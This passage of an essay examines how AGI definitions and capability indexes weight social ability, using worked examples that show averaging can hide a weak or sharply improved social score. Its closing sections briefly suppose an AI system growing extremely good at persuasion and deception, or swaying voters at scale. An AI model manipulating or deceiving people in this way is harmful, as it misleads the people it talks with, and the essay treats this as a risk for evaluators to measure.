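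So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper's profiles describe three imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say there are large gaps in the available tests of social cognition, metacognition, attention and learning. In a blog post, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon to build the missing tests.

The framework builds on *Levels of AGI* (2023), in which Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues arranged AI systems in a grid by performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the performance scale as running from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (outperforms all humans). Among narrow systems, Deep Blue is at Level 4, "virtuoso", because it does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults. No general system had reached that level.

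Placing a system in the general column requires first deciding which tasks make it general. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes *Levels of AGI* among "purportedly deflationary" accounts, which start with apparently neutral aims such as a common language for comparing models. But a list of tasks can't be entirely neutral. Including negotiation but not comforting the bereaved reflects a view about which abilities matter, as does leaving out both.

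### Definitions by economic value

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic performance rather than by a list of mental abilities, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, the labour market determines the weight of social ability. The social skills of nurses, teachers and sales staff count because employers pay partly for them, but consoling a friend for free does not. Because the definition requires only "most" valuable work, a system could qualify without being able to do the most social jobs, as long as these made up a minority of that work.

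Profit is an even cruder measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. A machine could also earn that much through one narrow social skill, such as selling people things they don't need.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Their definition of AGI leaves out physical work. The distinction is useful because a machine could match an educated adult's cognitive abilities and still cost more than the adult's salary.

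### What the main capability indexes leave out

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 59 tests into a single "general capability" scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models. The tests include chess puzzles, research mathematics, programming and office work. Judging by their names, none is specifically a test of theory of mind, emotion, negotiation or persuasion. Some probably contain social questions, since tests based on stories or a simulated company may involve understanding characters or colleagues.

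Epoch AI justifies using a single scale by pointing out that the tests largely agree. Across 17 of them, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.73, and 0.68 for pairs of tests from different categories. Most of these tests aren't social, so their agreement can't show whether models' social scores follow the same pattern. If they do, adding social tests would make little difference to the index, but otherwise the index is missing something important.

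Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models for businesses, publishes separate indexes for six professional fields. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, it weights abilities by how often they appear in real tasks. The law index gives 30% to legal knowledge, 25% to multi-step office work, 15% to reasoning, 15% to not making things up, 10% to long documents and 5% to using software. It has no separate component for interviewing a client or negotiating a settlement. The healthcare index has none for breaking bad news, although part of it covers patient support tasks in business software.

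The OECD, an international organisation that advises governments on economic policy, rates AI on nine scales, one of which is social interaction. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth represents full human equivalence. In the initial version, the OECD put AI at level 2 for social interaction and level 3 for language. The language and social interaction scales overlap, because the description of level 3 for language includes advanced social reasoning.

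### A system with one bad score

Suppose system A scores 80 on everything except social ability, where it scores 20, and system B scores 75 on everything. Which system has the higher overall score depends on how much weight social ability gets.

| Weight of social ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80 | 75 |
| 2% | 78.8 | 75 |
| 10% | 74 | 75 |

With a 2% weight, A's total is .98 × 80 + .02 × 20 = 78.8, so its very low social score lowers its total by only 1.2 points. With a 10% weight, A loses 6 points and falls behind B. The order changes at a weight of about 8.3%, and a designer could easily choose a weight on either side of that without noticing that the choice determined whether A or B came first.

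A profile would show System A's social score of 20 only if social ability had its own row. *A Definition of AGI* lists ten abilities and counts theory of mind as a fifth of one of them, on-the-spot reasoning. In a profile based on those ten, System A would score .8 × 80 + .2 × 20 = 68 for on-the-spot reasoning, which looks like a mild weakness in reasoning. DeepMind's profile would show the social weakness in a separate row.

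Averages also let strengths offset weaknesses. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to store new memories, and doubts that we could call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is hard to reconcile with adding up scores for each part.

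*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise notes that the AGI score is an ordinary average, and proposes a measure based on coherence instead. A geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, is one simple way to penalise unevenness. With a 10% weight for social ability, system A would get about 70 instead of 74. If its social score were zero, its total would also be zero. That total seems too low for a machine that can prove theorems, but it would be about right if the score measured fitness for a job in which every part is essential.

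### Comparing models, forecasting jobs and assessing manipulation

Someone who wants to know whether AI is improving faster than last year needs a consistent scale more than a complete one. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes trends in its index as very useful for detecting acceleration. Leaving out social ability is defensible here, because the available social tests are poor and including them could make the comparison less reliable. But calling the result "general capability" overstates what it measures. Giving social ability a 2% weight seems the worst option for this purpose, since it hardly affects the ranking but lets people say the index includes social ability.

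For predicting automation, the weight given to social ability should depend on the job. The OECD (2026) compares its ratings of AI with the abilities that different occupations need. The gaps were smaller for office support and larger for work that relies heavily on judgement or social interaction, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Yet sales occupations also had smaller gaps, so working with people isn't enough to show that a job is safe from AI.

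An average is also misleading when strength in one part of a job can't make up for weakness in another. System A's total of 74 doesn't mean it can do 74% of the negotiator's work. It might draft an excellent contract that the owner refuses to sign. The union could still use it for drafting and send a person to the meeting, so a forecaster has to know how easily an employer can divide the job. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues say that testing faculties can't replace testing a system on the work it will do.

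The total is mostly unhelpful for assessing the risk of manipulation. If an update raised system A's social score from 20 to 100, a 2% weight would raise its total only from 78.8 to 80.4. That would look like a routine improvement even though the system had become extremely good at influencing people. Social ability therefore needs its own score, and persuasion and deception probably need separate ones. A system could do well on social cognition as a whole because it was polite and cooperative, or badly because it was rude, and neither result would show how well it lies.

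The comparison group matters too. DeepMind's sample of ordinary adults would suit a test of whether a chatbot is as tactful as most people. But beating 99% of them wouldn't show how a system compares with a professional fraudster, and Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with champion debaters is more informative about this risk. Evaluators also need to find out what a system tends to do, which the DeepMind framework treats as a separate question from what it can do.

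### Whether a list of human abilities fits machines

Psychologists developed the CHC model from patterns in people's test scores, and those patterns may not hold for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They say that on-the-spot reasoning, which strongly predicts people's performance on other mental tests, need not do so for AI. They weight the ten abilities equally because they don't know which matter most in a machine.

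That is a reasonable reply to the charge that they favour one ability, but equal weights still depend on how the abilities are divided. McGrew's list of 16 treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but *A Definition of AGI* splits it into two, so long-term memory gets 20% of the total. If we merged them and weighted the remaining nine abilities equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 61%. If social ability were an eleventh ability instead of part of reasoning, it would get about 9% of the total.

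*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the CHC model but gives half the total to sensory and motor ability. A system with no body could therefore score at most 50%, however well it reasoned. The CHC model is compatible with giving these abilities half the weight or none, so it can't justify either choice by itself. Legg and Hutter's weighting by complexity avoids relying on human abilities, but it gives almost no weight to most dealings with people.

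Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one of many possible choices and that the total "could be misleading", and they recommend reporting the whole profile. This is good advice, but their abstract gives the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a single percentage is much easier to repeat than ten.

Burnell and colleagues call their list of abilities a starting point. They expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to machines, and are certain that machines will develop others that don't fit the list. They mention that AI systems can already generate images directly and sense distances with lasers. Their framework measures what a system accomplishes rather than how, so a machine can get credit for reaching a human result by a method humans don't use.

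This doesn't help with social abilities that no human has, such as holding millions of conversations at once. Suppose a canvasser talks to 10,000 people in his career and wins over one in four, while a machine talks to ten million and wins over one in twenty. He persuades 2,500 people and the machine persuades 500,000. A test that compared them one conversation at a time would rank the machine well below him. Anyone estimating the machine's influence on an election would have to count its many copies, even if we called them a resource rather than a skill, as Hanson might.
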